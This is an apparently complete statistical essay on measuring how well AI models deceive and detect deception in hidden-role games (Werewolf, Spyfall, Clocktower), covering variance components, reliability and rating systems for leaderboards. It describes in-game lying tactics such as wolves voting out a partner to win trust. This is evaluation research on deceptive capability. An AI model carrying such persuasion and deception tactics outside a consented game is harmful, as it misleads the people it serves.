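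R* depends heavily on how many games each person plays. Suppose half the players win 55% of their games in the long run and the other half win 45%. Getty and colleagues' formula for the expected value of R* gives about 0.09 after 10 games, 0.50 after 100 and 0.91 after 1,000. R* therefore measures how much skill affects a season's record rather than a single game.

The researchers place coin flipping at about 0, professional basketball near the skill end, and hockey lower than basketball, but they don't include poker. *Beyond Chance?* reports a correlation of 0.13 between players' ranks in the two half-years, which allows a rough estimate. When the two halves vary equally, R* equals 2r/(1 + r), where r is the correlation between them, so R* is about 0.23. That is probably too low for committed players, because many people in the data played few hands in the second half-year.

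People often quit after a run of losses, which made those with few games look worse than they were. Getty and colleagues therefore left out every player's last five games. FanDuel provided the data and part of the funding, but the researchers say it had no editorial control.

In *Dew-Becker v. Wu*, the Illinois court relied on their paper's finding about fantasy basketball contests. That finding came from a separate test that allows only two possibilities: either every player has a 50% chance of winning, or skill decides everything and players' win rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. The researchers calculated which of the two fits the records better. For fantasy basketball, it was always skill, however few games the players had.

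This test greatly overstates the evidence for skill. A record of 550 wins in 1,000 entries fits the skill hypothesis about six times better than the coin-toss hypothesis, even though Heeb's formula gives a skill share of only 10% for a single entry. The test also counts each entry separately, although Getty and colleagues acknowledge that people may submit several copies of the same team. Those copies tend to win or lose together. A person who enters one random team 100 times could easily win 90 of the entries, and the test would count this as strong evidence of skill. The test therefore can't support the conclusion that skill is always the dominant factor.

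### Ten models instead of thousands of players

Several of these methods need far more players than any AI leaderboard has. Heeb's style score uses hundreds of features, and with only ten models, some combination of those features would match the results perfectly by chance. The spread of ratings is also unreliable for small groups. With seven models, its standard error would be nearly 30% of the spread, and adding one very weak model would make the game seem to depend much more on skill.

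A correlation between two halves of a season has the same difficulty. Potter van Loon and colleagues compared their ten groups of players across the two half-years, giving every player equal weight, and found a correlation of 0.60, which fell short of the usual standard of significance. The same correlation across ten models would also fall short, but with Clocktower Radio's 27 models, a correlation of about 0.4 would be significant.

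Other methods work with only two models, provided they play enough games. An evaluator can test the apparent leader on new games, as Heeb did with poker winners, or use the critical repetition frequency to report how many games the better model needs before its lead exceeds the typical swing. Choosing the stronger model in advance, as Levitt and Miles did with players, also works for a single pair. But if the evaluator chooses the model with better scores in mathematics and coding, a win would be evidence that general ability helps, not that the model is a better liar. The relative skill index needs no real players, but evaluators can calculate it only for very small games.

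Controlled deals suit AI models best. Meyer and colleagues couldn't reasonably have asked 300 people to play the same 60 hands repeatedly, because people would remember the cards. A model with no memory of earlier games can start from the same roles and seats hundreds of times, and researchers can then repeat those games with a different model in its place. Models also don't run out of money or quit after a losing streak, so evaluations of them avoid two of the biases that poker and fantasy sports researchers had to correct.

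## Dividing the variance of game results into skill and luck

Statisticians estimate how much skill and luck each contribute to game results by splitting the variance of the results (their average squared distance from the mean) into variance components, one for each source. "Skill" here means role strength, not just skill at lying.

### A single game

In a hypothetical pool of models that all play the deceiver side against the same opponents, each model has its own probability of winning, p. Across the pool, p averages 40%, with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. In the long run, a model one standard deviation above the average wins 48% of its games, and one equally far below wins 32%.

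Pick one of these models at random, play one game, and let Y be 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The law of total variance, a basic theorem of probability, splits the variance of Y into two parts:

Var(Y) = Var(p) + average of p(1 − p)

The skill part is the variance of the models' win probabilities, 0.08² = 0.0064. The luck part is the average over the pool of p(1 − p), the variance of one game's result for a model with win probability p. That average is 0.40 − (0.40² + 0.0064) = 0.2336. The two parts add up to 0.24.

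Real differences between the models therefore explain 0.0064/0.24, or 2.7%, of the variance in single-game results. Skill can still matter when this share is small, because a single win or loss is a very crude measurement. For skill to explain half of the variance, the standard deviation of the models' true win rates would have to be about 35 percentage points, with many models winning almost always or almost never.

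### Many games

Over n games, the variance that luck adds to a model's win rate falls to 0.2336/n, while the variance from skill stays the same. The reliability of the win rate is therefore

R(n) = 0.0064 / (0.0064 + 0.2336/n)

Skill's share of the variance passes 0.5 when the variance from luck, 0.2336/n, drops below the variance from skill, 0.0064, which takes 37 games. Reaching 0.8 takes about 146 games. The last column of the table below assumes that the models' win probabilities follow a bell curve.

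| Games per model | Typical error from luck | Reliability | Chance that two random models finish in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 points | 0.21 | 65% |
| 37 | 8 points | 0.50 | 75% |
| 146 | 4 points | 0.80 | 85% |
| 329 | 2.7 points | 0.90 | 90% |

The 31 evil games that Clocktower Radio once listed for Opus 4.6 would give a reliability of 0.46 if the models on that board differed as much as these models do.

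Evaluators can't observe the real 8-point spread directly, because luck also spreads out the measured win rates. After 37 games each, the measured rates would have a standard deviation of about 11 points. To recover the real spread, an evaluator subtracts the average luck variance, p(1 − p)/n, from the variance of the measured rates.

Repeated games allow a check on this arithmetic. In *Multicultural Spyfall*, Wibowo, Elsetohy and colleagues (2026) had six models play Spyfall, a game in which four players know a secret place or food and a spy tries to identify it without being caught. They ran the same set of 598 games three times, with each model as the spy in about 100 games per run. The published spy win rates imply a standard deviation of about 8 points between models, excluding the weakest, Llama 3.1 8B. The formula predicts that luck should move each win rate by about 5 points from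 run to run, and the actual figure was 4.8.

The single games were much less repeatable than the win rates. The same side won all three times in only 62% of them.

### Half skill, half luck

Skill and luck contribute equally to the variance in win rates when reliability is 0.5, so 0.5 is one possible threshold for skill to predominate. By this threshold, the deceiver side in the example is a game of chance until the 37th game, when it becomes a game of skill. The threshold also agrees with Heeb's rule from the poker cases, because at a reliability of 0.5 the better of two randomly chosen models finishes ahead 75% of the time.

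Passing that point doesn't establish that model A beats model B, because one pair of models in four is still ranked in the wrong order. The error rate is much higher for models with similar win rates. If A's true win rate is 42% and B's is 40%, A has only a 57% chance of finishing ahead after 37 games and a 64% chance after 146.

A measured lead is also usually larger than the real one. Suppose A finishes 10 points ahead of B after 37 games. With a reliability of 0.5, the best estimate of the real lead is 5 points, and B still has a 27% chance of being the better model. If A had the same 10-point lead after 146 games, the best estimate would be 8 points, and B would have about a 6% chance of being better. The number of games needed to compare two particular models depends on the gap between them, which the reliability of the whole pool doesn't measure.

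### Opponents, prompts and game variants

So far, luck has been the only source of error. But a model's win rate also depends on its opponents, the prompt and the version of the game. A mixed-effects logistic model can estimate all of these at once:

log-odds of a deceiver win = average + model + opponent + prompt + variant + seed + model × opponent + model × prompt + model × variant

The seed is the random deal of roles and seats. An interaction term such as model × opponent represents some models doing unusually well or badly against particular opponents. Working in log-odds keeps every predicted probability between 0 and 1. Near a probability of 40%, a standard deviation of 8 percentage points is about 0.33 in log-odds.

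A mixed model contains two kinds of effects. For a fixed effect, it estimates a separate number for each condition. For a random effect, it treats the conditions as a sample and estimates the variance of the population they came from. *Investigating Experiential Effects in Online Chess using a Hierarchical Bayesian Analysis* (2025) uses a random effect for each player's ability and fixed effects for the colour of the pieces and the rating gap. In Mafia, the side an AI model plays would replace colour.

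The method needs both wins and losses. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) fits a statistical model of this kind to the successes of teams of AI agents, but ten of the thirteen language models tested never succeeded. The results therefore can't show how the experimental condition changed those language models' odds of success. The same problem arises when a deceiver loses every game.

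If one opponent is easy for everybody and every model faces it equally often, this main effect raises all the win rates and leaves the models' order unchanged, whereas an interaction can change the order. Main effects still matter a great deal for interpreting a win rate on its own. In *SocialGym* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026), GPT-5-mini's werewolves won 89% of their games against other models but only 37% against villagers played by GPT-5-mini.

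The role draw can also be a large source of variance. Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Game Arena*, analysed 31,472 eight-player Werewolf games and warned that raw win rates mix a model's skill with its luck in the roles it gets. If wolves win 60% of games, villagers win 40%, and a quarter of the players are wolves, the role draw adds 0.2² × 1/4 × 3/4 = 0.0075 to the variance of a player's result, more than skill does in the example.

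Interactions also limit how much playing more games can help. Suppose the models' win probabilities shift by 5 points (one standard deviation) depending on the opponent, and by 4 points depending on the prompt. If there are no other interactions, the reliability becomes

R = 0.0064 / (0.0064 + 0.0025/opponents + 0.0016/prompts + 0.2295/games)

With 400 games per model against one opponent under one prompt, the reliability is 0.58. Playing ten times as many games in the same setup would raise it only to 0.61. Spreading the original 400 games over five opponents and four prompts would raise it to 0.81. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) describes a similar error component in benchmarks scored by AI judges and says that running more test items to reduce it is futile.

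This calculation comes from generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972 for psychological and educational tests. A generalizability study estimates the variance components, and a decision study uses them to predict the reliability of untested designs. The evaluator must first specify what the scores should distinguish, in this case models, and which conditions could acceptably replace the ones tested. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) concludes that a benchmark has no reliability by itself, because reliability also depends on those choices.

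A design with only one game in each combination of model, opponent and prompt can't distinguish luck from an interaction among all three. *Ask Which, Not How Good* therefore uses three runs per combination.

### Which sources count as random

Whether a source counts as fixed or random depends on the claim:

| Source | Fixed if the claim is about | Random if the claim is about |
|---|---|---|
| Opponents | fooling GPT-5.4 | fooling leading models in general |
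| Prompts | play under one published prompt | play under any reasonable prompt |
| Game variant | seven-player Mafia | hidden-role games |
| Models | whether A deceives better than B | how much models differ |

Seeds are random in every case, since nobody cares about one particular deal.

An evaluator who replays one match-up a thousand times under one prompt may get almost the same win rate every time. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using AI models to rate language learners, explains why such consistency can mislead. Any peculiarity of the prompt stays the same in every run, so agreement between runs supports conclusions about that prompt only. Similarly, high reliability with a single set of opponents supports conclusions about those opponents only.

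Treating opponents as random also requires a reasonable sample of them. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) treats essay tasks and raters as random because they represent larger sets of possible tasks and raters. Five opponents from the same company would be a poor sample of leading models, even if they were labeled as random in the analysis software.

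The prompts must also all measure the same thing. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) makes this a formal condition for averaging over them. A prompt that tells a model it may lie measures ability, while one that leaves the choice to the model also measures willingness. Averaging over the two would treat a real difference between two traits as noise. The same paper notes that the effects of settings such as temperature, which controls how random a model's outputs are, don't average out when every game uses the same settings. An evaluator can only repeat the games at other settings and report how the results change.

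### How large the components are

Results from Spyfall, a hidden-role game, allow a rough estimate. The choice of model for the spy explains about 10% of the variance in single-game results, and the choice of model for the other four players explains about 30%. Most of the remaining 60% is luck. Wibowo and colleagues measured an agreement of 0.47 between the three runs, which is consistent with this estimate because it roughly equals the share of variance due to everything they held constant. The detectors' model explains about three times as much variance as the deceiver's, although much of that comes from Llama 3.1 8B, which won only about 12% of its games on the detector side.

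The next closest evidence comes from card games. In *GENSTRAT*, Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026) generated 50 new two-player betting games and had 12 models play more than 40,000 matches. They estimated each model's strength in each game and split the variance in strength into a general part and a model × game interaction. The raw interaction was 62% as large as the general part, but about half of it was noise, and correcting for that lowered the figure to 34%. Strength therefore carried over well from game to game. The games allow bluffing but no conversation, so results may differ in games where players talk.

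In other evaluations, conditions matter more. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested models on four safety benchmarks with four scaffolds (the software around a model). The model × benchmark interaction made up 58.8% of the random variance, so a model that did well on one benchmark often did worse on another. The estimates are very imprecise because only five models had complete results. Three alternative analyses gave reliabilities of 0.00, 0.37 and 0.58 for the overall ranking, and all three intervals included zero.

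AI agents' scores also vary a lot between repeated attempts by the same agent. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) varied the model, the instructions, the time limit and two other settings of a coding agent that worked on scientific tasks. Among serious attempts, the configuration explained 46.1% of the variance in scores, and the rest was variation between runs of the same configuration. By the reliability formula, using five runs raises reliability from 0.46 to 0.81, which fits the paper's recommendation of about five. The amount of information the agent received affected scores more than which of the three main models it used.

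*Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) found that the prompt affected the originality of answers almost as much as the model did, but hardly affected fluency. *AMEL* (2026) measured how much earlier messages bias an AI judge, and found that the model and the item together accounted for very little of the variance.

| Evaluation | Model or configuration | Other named sources | Repetition or unexplained |
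|---|---|---|---|
| Spyfall, single games (Wibowo and colleagues, rough estimate) | deceiver 10%, detectors 30% | – | 60% |
| Betting games, noise removed (Shadarevian and colleagues) | 75% | model × game 25% | – |
| Scientific tasks (Wiedmann and colleagues) | 46% | – | 54% |
| Originality (*Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*) | 41% | prompt 36% | 11% |
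| Fluency (same paper) | 51% | prompt 4% | 34% |
| Bias of AI judges (*AMEL*) | 3% | item 7% | 91% |

These percentages aren't directly comparable. A single win or loss contains much more luck than a graded score, so differences between models are bound to explain a smaller share of its variance. Some games also separate players more than others. *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues, 2026) tested the same ten models in several simple games. On a scale from 0 to 100, their scores ranged from 8 to 49 in a game where two firms choose how much to produce, but only from 48.5 to 50.6 in one where players divide troops among battlefields.

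Some published figures also measure variation between questions rather than between agents. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) reports intraclass correlations of 0.30 to 0.77 for agents on GAIA, a set of questions that require reasoning and tools. An intraclass correlation is the share of variance that comes from differences between the things being compared, which in this case are questions. A high value means that an agent reliably gets some questions right and others wrong.

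### Deception and general ability

Even a perfectly reliable win rate can measure something other than deception skill. With all six models included, the spy win rates in the repeated Spyfall games had a reliability of 0.93. But spies won mostly by guessing the secret food or place from other players' hints. In the study's games in languages other than English, each model's spies got an innocent player voted out in only 0.7% to 6.5% of games.

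General competence includes finishing the game. *A Statistical Framework for Game-Based AI Evaluation* uses about 38,000 two-player matches to model premature endings, such as timeouts and repeated invalid moves, separately from the results of completed games. The same approach would keep forfeits like those in the MindGames competition out of a deception score.

An evaluator can separate out more of the general ability by analyzing both sides of the game together. The analysis estimates a deceiver effect and a detector effect for each AI model, and how strongly the two effects correlate. It treats side as a fixed factor because the game has only these two sides.

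He et al. rated ten models separately as deceivers and as detectors in six hidden-role games. The gap between two models can differ greatly between these roles. In Resistance, where hidden spies sabotage missions, GPT-5-mini and the much smaller Qwen2.5-3B were only 26 Elo points apart as spies (1076 and 1050) but 693 points apart as the spies' opponents (1296 and 603). In Undercover, where the minority gets a slightly different secret word, detector ratings ranged from 815 to 1521 and deceiver ratings only from 781 to 995, so an overall rating in that game mostly reflects detection skill.

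General ability still seems to matter a lot. Across the ten models, the combined hidden-role ratings had a rank correlation of 0.81 with scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, and 0.90 with scores on a test of understanding what other people believe. The models range from one with 1.7 billion parameters to GPT-5-mini, so these correlations may partly reflect how unequal the models are.

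Subtracting the detector-side score from the deceiver-side score is an obvious way to remove what the two have in common. Unfortunately, it also removes much of the signal. Put both scores on a scale where each has a variance of 1, and suppose each has a reliability of 0.8. Each then consists of 0.8 real variance and 0.2 luck. If the scores correlate at 0.6 and their errors are independent, then

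variance of the difference = 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.6 = 0.8

real variance of the difference = 0.8 + 0.8 − 2 × 0.6 = 0.4

The reliability of the difference is 0.4/0.8, or only 0.5, because subtraction cancels the real ability that the scores share, while their error variances add up. Raising this reliability to 0.8 would take four times as many games, or about 584 on each side instead of 146 in the running example.

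A slightly better method is to predict each model's deceiver-side score from its detector-side score and use the difference between the actual and predicted scores. With the same numbers, that difference has a reliability of about 0.58. But the prediction is imprecise if it is based on only ten models.

Both methods measure whether a model is unusually good at deceiving for its general level, rather than how well it can deceive. Understanding what others believe helps a player to lie and to catch liars, so removing everything the two sides share also removes part of deception skill. A model that excels at both lying and catching liars could have a difference of zero and still be the best liar in the pool. Assessing how well a model can deceive requires the deceiver-side score itself, along with evidence of how the model won.

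He et al. replayed 270 Werewolf games without the discussion phase, using the same models, roles and deals. The gap between the highest and lowest rating shrank from 725 Elo points to 232, so most of the difference between models depended on talking. Talking helped the honest side more than the liars in these games. The wolves won 73% of games without discussion, up from 56% with it, because the Seer could no longer share what it had learned. Replacing discussion with a private turn for each player to reason restored little of what the villagers had lost.

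### The choice of models

Variance shares depend on which models are in the pool, which is a common objection to them. In the repeated Spyfall games, the six models' win rates as spies have a standard deviation of 16 points and a reliability of 0.93, and skill accounts for roughly 10% of the variance in a single game. Without Llama 3.1 8B's spies, the standard deviation drops to 8 points, the reliability to 0.71, and skill's share to about 2%, even though the other five models have not changed.

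Removing a weak model can also make conditions seem more important. When Shadarevian and colleagues left out Llama 3.3 70B, by far the weakest of their 12 models, the interaction with the game rose from 34% to 65% of the general part. The estimate became very uncertain, with an interval from 14% to 131%, because so few models were left to differ in general strength.

The objection rules out statements such as "Werewolf is 3% skill", much as it did for Heeb's skill share in poker. It matters less if the evaluator reports the skill and luck components separately. A standard deviation of 8 points among named models describes those models, and readers can calculate what it implies for a different number of games. The luck variance of a single game also hardly depends on the pool. It is 0.25 for a model that wins half its games and 0.21 for one that wins 30%.

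Evaluators can also repeat the analysis, leaving out one model at a time, as in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model, and how much is the instrument?* (2026). This shows whether one very weak model produces most of the skill variance. If it does, they can report the reliability among the remaining models, which are usually the ones people want to compare.

A small pool of models also makes the estimated spread uncertain. If the win rates of ten models have a standard deviation of 8 points, the 95% interval for the standard deviation in the population they came from runs from about 5.5 to 14.6 points, even if every win rate is known exactly. The number of games needed for a reliability of 0.5 could then range from 11 to 79.

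## Rating models and what each assumes

Variance components describe how much the AI models in a pool differ. Rating methods go further by giving each model a number that can be used to predict which models will beat which. All of these methods make assumptions about what causes wins, and hidden-role games violate several of those assumptions.

### Elo and the order of the games

Elo ratings change after every game by k × (S − E), where S is the player's actual score, E is the expected score, and k sets the size of the change. Lambrecht used this rule for poker players. The winner takes points from the loser, and takes more when the win was unexpected. Each update starts from the current ratings, so the final ratings depend on the order of the games.

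Suppose A and B both start with an Elo rating of 1500, k is 32, and they play ten games against each other. If A wins the first five and B wins the last five, B finishes about 50 points ahead despite the 5–5 record. Reversing the order of the wins puts A ahead by the same amount.

Giving recent games more weight makes sense for people, who improve and decline. *A state-space perspective on modelling and inference for online skill rating* (Duffield, Power and Rimella) recommends state-space models, in which a hidden skill changes over time and each result is imperfect evidence of it. But the skill of an AI model with fixed weights and a fixed prompt doesn't change between games, so any effect of game order on its rating is luck.

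Basic Elo also ignores which side each player was on, so luck in the role draw affects the ratings too.

### Bradley–Terry

The Bradley–Terry model uses the same formula as Elo for the chance of winning, but fits the ratings to all the games at once, so their order doesn't matter. It chooses the ratings that make the actual results most probable. With these ratings, each AI model's expected number of wins equals its actual number. Clocktower Radio's *Changelog* (2026) reports that switching from Elo to Bradley–Terry on April 4 gave "similar but more stable" ratings.

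The method can also compare models that have never played each other. If A beats B in seven games out of ten and B beats C in seven out of ten, each lead is 147 Elo points. A should then lead C by 294 points and win 84% of their games. Such indirect evidence is weak, however. Each 147-point lead has a standard error of about 120 points, so the 95% interval for A's lead over C runs from about −40 to 630.

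Bradley–Terry assumes that one number fully describes a player, that this number is the same against every opponent, and that the game itself doesn't change. An AI model that has won every game gets an infinite rating, because a higher rating always makes a perfect record more probable. Statisticians usually fix this by adding a prior, an initial assumption that pulls extreme ratings towards the average.

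### TrueSkill and the strength of a team

Elo and Bradley–Terry were made for contests between two players, so they work for hidden-role games only if one model controls each side. Microsoft built TrueSkill for team games on Xbox Live. It describes each player by two numbers, an estimated skill μ and an uncertainty σ, and it treats a team's strength as the sum of its members' skills. The chance that team 1 wins is

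Φ( (sum of team 1's μ − sum of team 2's μ) / √(nβ² + sum of all σ²) )

Here n is the total number of players, β measures how much a player's performance varies from game to game, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution.

Summing skills gives poor predictions in Werewolf because the teams differ in size. New players usually start with μ = 25, σ = 8.3 and β = 4.2. Six new villagers therefore have a total skill of 150 against 50 for two new wolves, and TrueSkill gives the villagers a better than 99.9% chance of winning. If eliminations were random, they would win 23% of these games. Someone using TrueSkill for Werewolf has to add a term for the sides or replace the sum with an average.

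TrueSkill treats a team's skill as the sum of its members' skills, which may not hold for wolves. An excellent liar and a careless partner can have the same total skill as two average wolves, but the careless one may give them both away. A wolf's elimination can also help its team. Foaster describes how one version of Moonshot's Kimi K2 often led the vote against its own partner, which made the villagers trust it for the rest of the game. TrueSkill would credit both the sacrificed wolf and the survivor with the win, and it would need many games with different partners to separate their contributions.

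TextArena, a platform where language models play text-based games, uses TrueSkill to give each model a separate rating for each game. These ratings distinguish skill at Mafia from skill at poker, but within a game they don't separate skill at lying from skill at catching liars.

### Plackett–Luce and finishing orders

Some games end with a whole order of finish. The Plackett–Luce model, which *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) describes as a generalisation of Bradley–Terry, treats that order as a series of draws from an urn. Each player i has a positive strength λᵢ. The chance of finishing first is the player's share of the total strength. The winner then leaves the urn, and the same rule decides second place among the rest. For three players, the chance of the order A, B, C is

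λ_A / (λ_A + λ_B + λ_C) × λ_B / (λ_B + λ_C)

With only two players, this is the Bradley–Terry formula, and a strength ten times as great corresponds to a lead of 400 Elo points.

Murphy (2026), in *Agent Island*, applied a simplified version of the formula to a game based on the television show *Survivor*. Seven AI models start the game, and in each of five rounds the remaining players talk in private, make speeches and vote one player out. The five eliminated players then choose the winner from the last two. Murphy used only who won each game, which requires only the first factor of the formula, and acknowledges that rewarding only first place means it takes longer to learn how good each model is.

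In 999 games among 49 models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came first with a strength of 5.64 and a 95% interval from 3.73 to 7.97. It won 68 of its 152 games, or 45%, whereas an average player would win one in seven. GPT-5.2 was second with 3.10. The ratio of their strengths corresponds to about 104 Elo points, or a 64% chance that GPT-5.5 finishes ahead of GPT-5.2. Murphy puts the probability that GPT-5.5 is really stronger than GPT-5.2 at 99.8%, but the probability that GPT-5.2 is stronger than third-placed GPT-5.3-Codex at only about 66%.

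The prior matters a lot for models with few games. Each model starts with an expected strength of 1. GPT-5.4 Pro lost its only game but still has a strength of 0.89, which ranks it 20th, just ahead of a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that won 28 of 281 games. The interval for GPT-5.4 Pro, from 0.02 to 3.35, shows that almost nothing is known about its strength, but the ranks alone don't show this.

Plackett–Luce assumes that the odds between two players don't depend on who else is playing. Murphy found evidence against this. Eliminated players were 8.3 percentage points more likely to vote for a finalist from their own company, and the effect was 15.7 points for OpenAI's finalists. So an OpenAI model does better when other OpenAI models are on the jury. This probably explains little of GPT-5.5's lead, since the average jury had only about one OpenAI member, which would add less than a fifth of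 a vote.

Agent Island involves a lot of persuasion but has no secret minority. In a hidden-role game, finishing order is a poor measure of who played well. In Patel's Clocktower game, for example, the good players executed Astra's minion early, and that execution won the game for evil.

The winner-only formula could still be useful for games with three factions, such as Mittal's Werewolf with a Jester, but its assumption about odds fails there even when skill plays no part. If exiles are random, the wolves win about 3.1 games for each villager win when the Jester is present, and about 2.3 when another villager replaces him.

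### A rating for each side

For games with two sides, it is better to extend Bradley–Terry by giving every model two ratings. When copies of model A play the deceivers and copies of model B play the detectors,

log-odds of a deceiver win = side advantage + A's deceiver rating − B's detector rating

The side advantage, which can be large, is how much the game favours the deceivers when average models play. *CaM-Wolf* (2026) reports that werewolves won notably more often than villagers with every language model and prompting method it tested. But on Clocktower Radio, the evil team had won only 532 of 1,322 games (40%) in the earlier standings, which is equivalent to a deficit of about 69 Elo points.

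A site for playing the board game Terra Mystica online faced much the same problem. Its players choose among factions with different powers, and they disagreed about whether certain factions won only because good players chose them, or certain players won only because they chose good factions. The site therefore rated players and factions at the same time, and added the two ratings to predict a result.

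The site's operator tested this on later games that were not used to set the ratings. Predicting 50% for every game gave a total squared error of 7,386. An Elo system that ignored factions reduced this to 6,612, and adding faction ratings reduced it to 6,471. TrueSkill's error fell from 6,658 to 6,474 when it treated each faction as a teammate of the player using it. Accounting for factions therefore made far more difference than the choice between Elo and TrueSkill.

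In that system, each player still has one skill for all factions. The formula for hidden-role games needs a second rating per model because lying and catching liars are such different jobs. (The Mini-Mafia benchmark goes further and rates three roles.)

The formula still assumes that a good liar is equally good against everyone, after allowing for how well each opponent detects lies. Grok 4's wolves fooled gpt-oss but not Qwen3, which is consistent with this assumption because Qwen3 may be the better detector. If another model's wolves fooled Qwen3 but not gpt-oss, the two results together would contradict it.

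The formula also counts a forfeit as an ordinary win unless an evaluator models forfeits separately, as *A Statistical Framework for Game-Based AI Evaluation* does for two-player games.

### What the results can determine

Game results determine only the differences between ratings. The predictions stay the same if every deceiver rating rises by 100 points and the side advantage falls by 100, or if every deceiver rating and every detector rating rises by 100. An evaluator therefore has to fix two numbers by convention, for instance by setting the average deceiver rating and the average detector rating to zero. With ten models, the formula has 21 unknowns, and the results can determine 19 of them.

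A model with a deceiver rating of 80 and a detector rating of 40 is 80 points better than the average deceiver and 40 points better than the average detector. Those averages have no common scale, so the model isn't necessarily better at lying than at catching liars.

For the same reason, ratings can't show why one side wins so often. The wolves' high win rates in *CaM-Wolf* could come from rules that favour wolves, from models that lie well or from models that detect lies badly. The paper attributes the size of the gap mainly to the agents' limitations as villagers, which is plausible, but any of the three causes would produce the same ratings. Comparing the win rate with the no-skill baseline would help to separate the effect of the rules from the effect of the players' skill.

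### Why two models are not enough

Suppose A and B play thousands of games against each other and take each side equally often. A's wolves win 70% of their games against B's villagers, and B's wolves win 50% against A's villagers. Since the two pairs of wolves faced different villagers, A may be 147 Elo points better at lying, or the two may lie equally well while A is 147 points better at catching wolves. More games between A and B would never distinguish these explanations, because the results determine only the sum of A's advantage in lying and its advantage in catching wolves.

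Games against a third model, C, can show whether A's advantage comes from lying or detection. If A's wolves and B's wolves both win 60% of their games against C's villagers, A and B lie equally well, and A's whole advantage is in detection. Games between A's wolves and A's own villagers would also help, because both models' wolves would then have faced A's villagers.

The match-ups form a network with two points for each model, one for its deceiver side and one for its detector side. Each match-up joins a deceiver point to a detector point, and two ratings are comparable only if a chain of match-ups connects them. With only A and B, the network has two separate pieces with one deceiver point in each, so the two models' deceiver ratings can't be compared. With three models that all play both sides against one another, all six points are connected.

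If every model plays only against copies of itself, as in Bailis and colleagues' test of whether Werewolf Arena was balanced, no games link one model's ratings to another's. A model whose wolves win 80% of these games could be very good at lying or very bad at detecting lies. The same problem arises, less obviously, when a leaderboard adds a group of new models that play mostly among themselves. A few games between the groups make the ratings comparable in principle, but the comparison is only as precise as those few games allow.

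An overall rating hides all of this. If A and B play each side equally often, A's overall lead is roughly

½ × (A's lead as deceiver + A's lead as detector)

Astra's 430-point lead over Opus 4.6 could therefore mean a 430-point lead at both detection and deception, or an 860-point lead at detection and none at deception.

### Foaster's wolves and villagers

Foaster has added models since its first round robin of seven, and its site now profiles ten. These are the separate ratings of five of them:

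| Model | As wolf | As villager |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1508 | 1476 |
| Kimi K2 | 1168 | 1091 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1163 | 1360 |
| Grok 4 | 1134 | 1312 |
| GPT-5-mini | 1107 | 1239 |

Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are 5 points apart as wolves but 269 points apart as villagers. Grok 4.1 Fast and DeepSeek V3.2 show a similar pattern on Clocktower Radio.

The number of games behind these ratings is unclear. Foaster writes that each pair played ten matches in a "role-balanced" series, which suggests five games with each model as the wolves. The Decoder's report, however, gives ten games per role. Each model would therefore have played wolf in either 30 or 60 games in the first round robin.

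Near a 50% win rate, one percentage point corresponds to about seven Elo points. The standard error of a wolf rating is therefore at least 63 points after 30 games and 45 after 60. The 95% margin on the difference between two models is about 175 points after 30 games each and 125 after 60. Seven of the ten wolves have ratings between 1077 and 1172, so their order could easily be due to luck. GPT-5's lead of 266 points over the next wolf, xAI's Grok 4 Fast, is probably real, although ratings are less precise for a model that wins nearly all its games. Gemini's advantage over Kimi K2 as a villager is probably real too.

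GPT-5 stands out more as a wolf than as a villager. It leads the next-best wolf by 266 points, while its lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro, the next-best villager among models with published profiles, is 116. Its wolf rating is also 32 points higher than its villager rating, but this doesn't mean that it lies better than it detects lies.

Part of GPT-5's success as a wolf comes from the mayoral election. According to Foaster, its wolves always run for mayor, promise the village order and accountability, and almost always win, which lets them break ties. Persuading the villagers to elect a wolf is deception, but this skill would matter less in a version of Werewolf without a mayor, and GPT-5's wolf rating might be lower.

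### Clocktower Radio's top four

Clocktower Radio fits one Bradley–Terry rating per model to the results of its mirrored games. In the earlier standings, with 95% margins, Kimi K2.6 was first at 1747 ± 105, MiMo-V2.5-Pro second at 1743 ± 101 and GPT-5.2 (Medium) fourth at 1698 ± 61. Kimi led GPT-5.2 by 49 points, but the margin on that difference is about √(105² + 61²) = 121 points.

The published win rates allow a rough estimate of separate ratings for each side. Kimi won 25 of its 34 evil games, which is 177 Elo points above even odds. The average evil team was 69 points below even odds, so Kimi's evil rating is about 246 points above average. The same calculation for the other two models gives:

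| Model | Matches | Evil win rate | Evil rating | Good win rate | Good rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 34 | 74% | +246 ± 132 | 76% | +136 ± 138 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 26 | 58% | +123 ± 135 | 88% | +285 ± 209 |
| GPT-5.2 (Medium) | 82 | 63% | +164 ± 78 | 76% | +128 ± 88 |

These estimates assume that all three faced average opponents. A proper fit would use the individual match-ups and correct for differences in the opposition.

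MiMo ranked second overall because of its results in good roles. Its rating in evil roles is lower than that of GPT-5.2, which ranked fourth overall, but the gap is only about half a standard error, so either model could be the better deceiver.

Kimi's lead over GPT-5.2 when playing evil is larger, at 10 percentage points, but it has a standard error of 9 points. Two equally good deceivers would have more than a one-in-four chance of differing by 10 points or more. By the May standings on Clocktower Radio, Kimi had dropped to 62%, only 2 points ahead of GPT-5.2.

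The game also changed while results were coming in. In March, Clocktower Radio shortened the day, limited private messages to two recipients at a time and let nominated players defend themselves before anyone else spoke. On April 28 it fixed an error that had ended some games incorrectly. Any of these changes could help one side or favour some models. If the ratings include games from before the changes, models that joined at different times have played partly different versions of the game, and Bradley–Terry does not account for this difference.

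Since March 25, a game has been void if a model keeps making errors after several retries. This makes the ratings easier to interpret, because models no longer win when an opponent's software call fails, as often happened at MindGames.

### Cycles

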